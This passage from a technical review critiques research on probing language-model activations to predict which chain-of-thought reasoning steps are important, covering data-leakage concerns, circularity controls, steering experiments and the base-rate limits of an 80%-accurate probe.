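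The 80% accuracy may be somewhat too high. Nikankin and colleagues divided labeled steps into training and test sets, apparently without keeping all the steps from a trace in the same set. Steps in an abandoned line of reasoning may share both a label and similar activations, so a probe could learn to recognize the passage. In a related experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) avoided this by splitting the data by question. Nikankin and colleagues also found that a probe on a network with random parameters did better than chance, though clearly worse than their other probes. The accuracy they report is the best on the test set over 30 rounds of training.

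### Checking for circularity

The labels come from a search guided by gradients, which come from inside the model, so the probe might have learned only to predict the gradients. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by training probes on labels from the search in random order, which uses no gradients. Accuracy was between 74.9% and 82.6%, close to the original results. With randomly assigned labels, it was 50%.

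This is good evidence that the probe does not depend on the gradient ranking. But both searches use the same removal tests, so the control can't show that the labels measure importance beyond what those tests detect. One test uses perplexity, so the probe may partly predict which steps raise the probability the model gives to the text that follows. The other uses forced answers, which understate the importance of plans.

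A step labeled "important" in this experiment may also have no effect by itself. The researchers deleted single steps from otherwise complete traces, or replaced them with filler text, paraphrases or averaged activations. In the vast majority of cases, these changes did not meaningfully affect whether the model could still answer correctly. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, as in the earlier example of two steps that state the same value. The label therefore means that a step belongs to one small set of steps that works, and another search might have kept a different step.

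Labels from resampling would provide a more independent test. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains small probes to predict importance scores based on resampling, and reports that the probes reliably identify important sentences.

### From prediction to effect

A probe's output is correlational even when its labels come from an intervention. Training finds whatever pattern in the activations varies with the label. That pattern might represent the step's importance or something that often accompanies it, such as the introduction of a new equation. In the second case, the probe could fail on programming problems or on traces from a model trained to write differently. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the pattern. *U-Space* (2026) makes the same point about reading a model's uncertainty from its activations, so it also changes the activations to see whether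 the output changes.

Such checks have given different results. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) predicts, before a model has written any reasoning, whether it will call a tool, with above 90% accuracy in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Pushing the activations along the corresponding direction changed some of the decisions, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found that models were easier to steer at tokens where they were more uncertain. The closest evidence for step importance is the steering experiment in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, where a direction's effect grew roughly in proportion to the causal scores of the steps used to build it.

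Mehrafarin and Konstas could predict which activations would lead a model to the correct answer, but an average direction based on those activations did not improve accuracy. They copied the activation at each token of a trace into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labeled it by whether the answer became correct. Given one activation that produced a correct answer and one that did not, a probe ranked the first higher 84% of the time for a Llama model and 80% for a Qwen model, averaged over 25 tasks. They then computed the average difference between the two kinds of activation for each task. Turning the model's state towards this direction left Llama's accuracy at 46% and lowered Qwen's from 52% to 50%. Directions computed separately for each question raised accuracy to about 85%, but computing one requires knowing which activations had produced the correct answer.

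A probe can help find important steps even if the model doesn't use the pattern the probe detects, as long as its predictions agree with the effects measured by intervening on new traces. But when important steps are rare, a probe with 80% accuracy on a balanced test can still be wrong about most of the steps it flags. If 18 of 1,000 steps are important and the probe classifies about 80% of each kind correctly, it will flag about 14 of the 18 along with about 196 unimportant steps, so only about 7% of the flagged steps would be important.

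That may still be enough for a first selection. Resampling the 210 flagged steps would take about a fifth of the computation needed for all 1,000 and could find most of the important steps. The researcher would also have to resample a random sample of the unflagged steps to estimate how many important ones the probe had missed.
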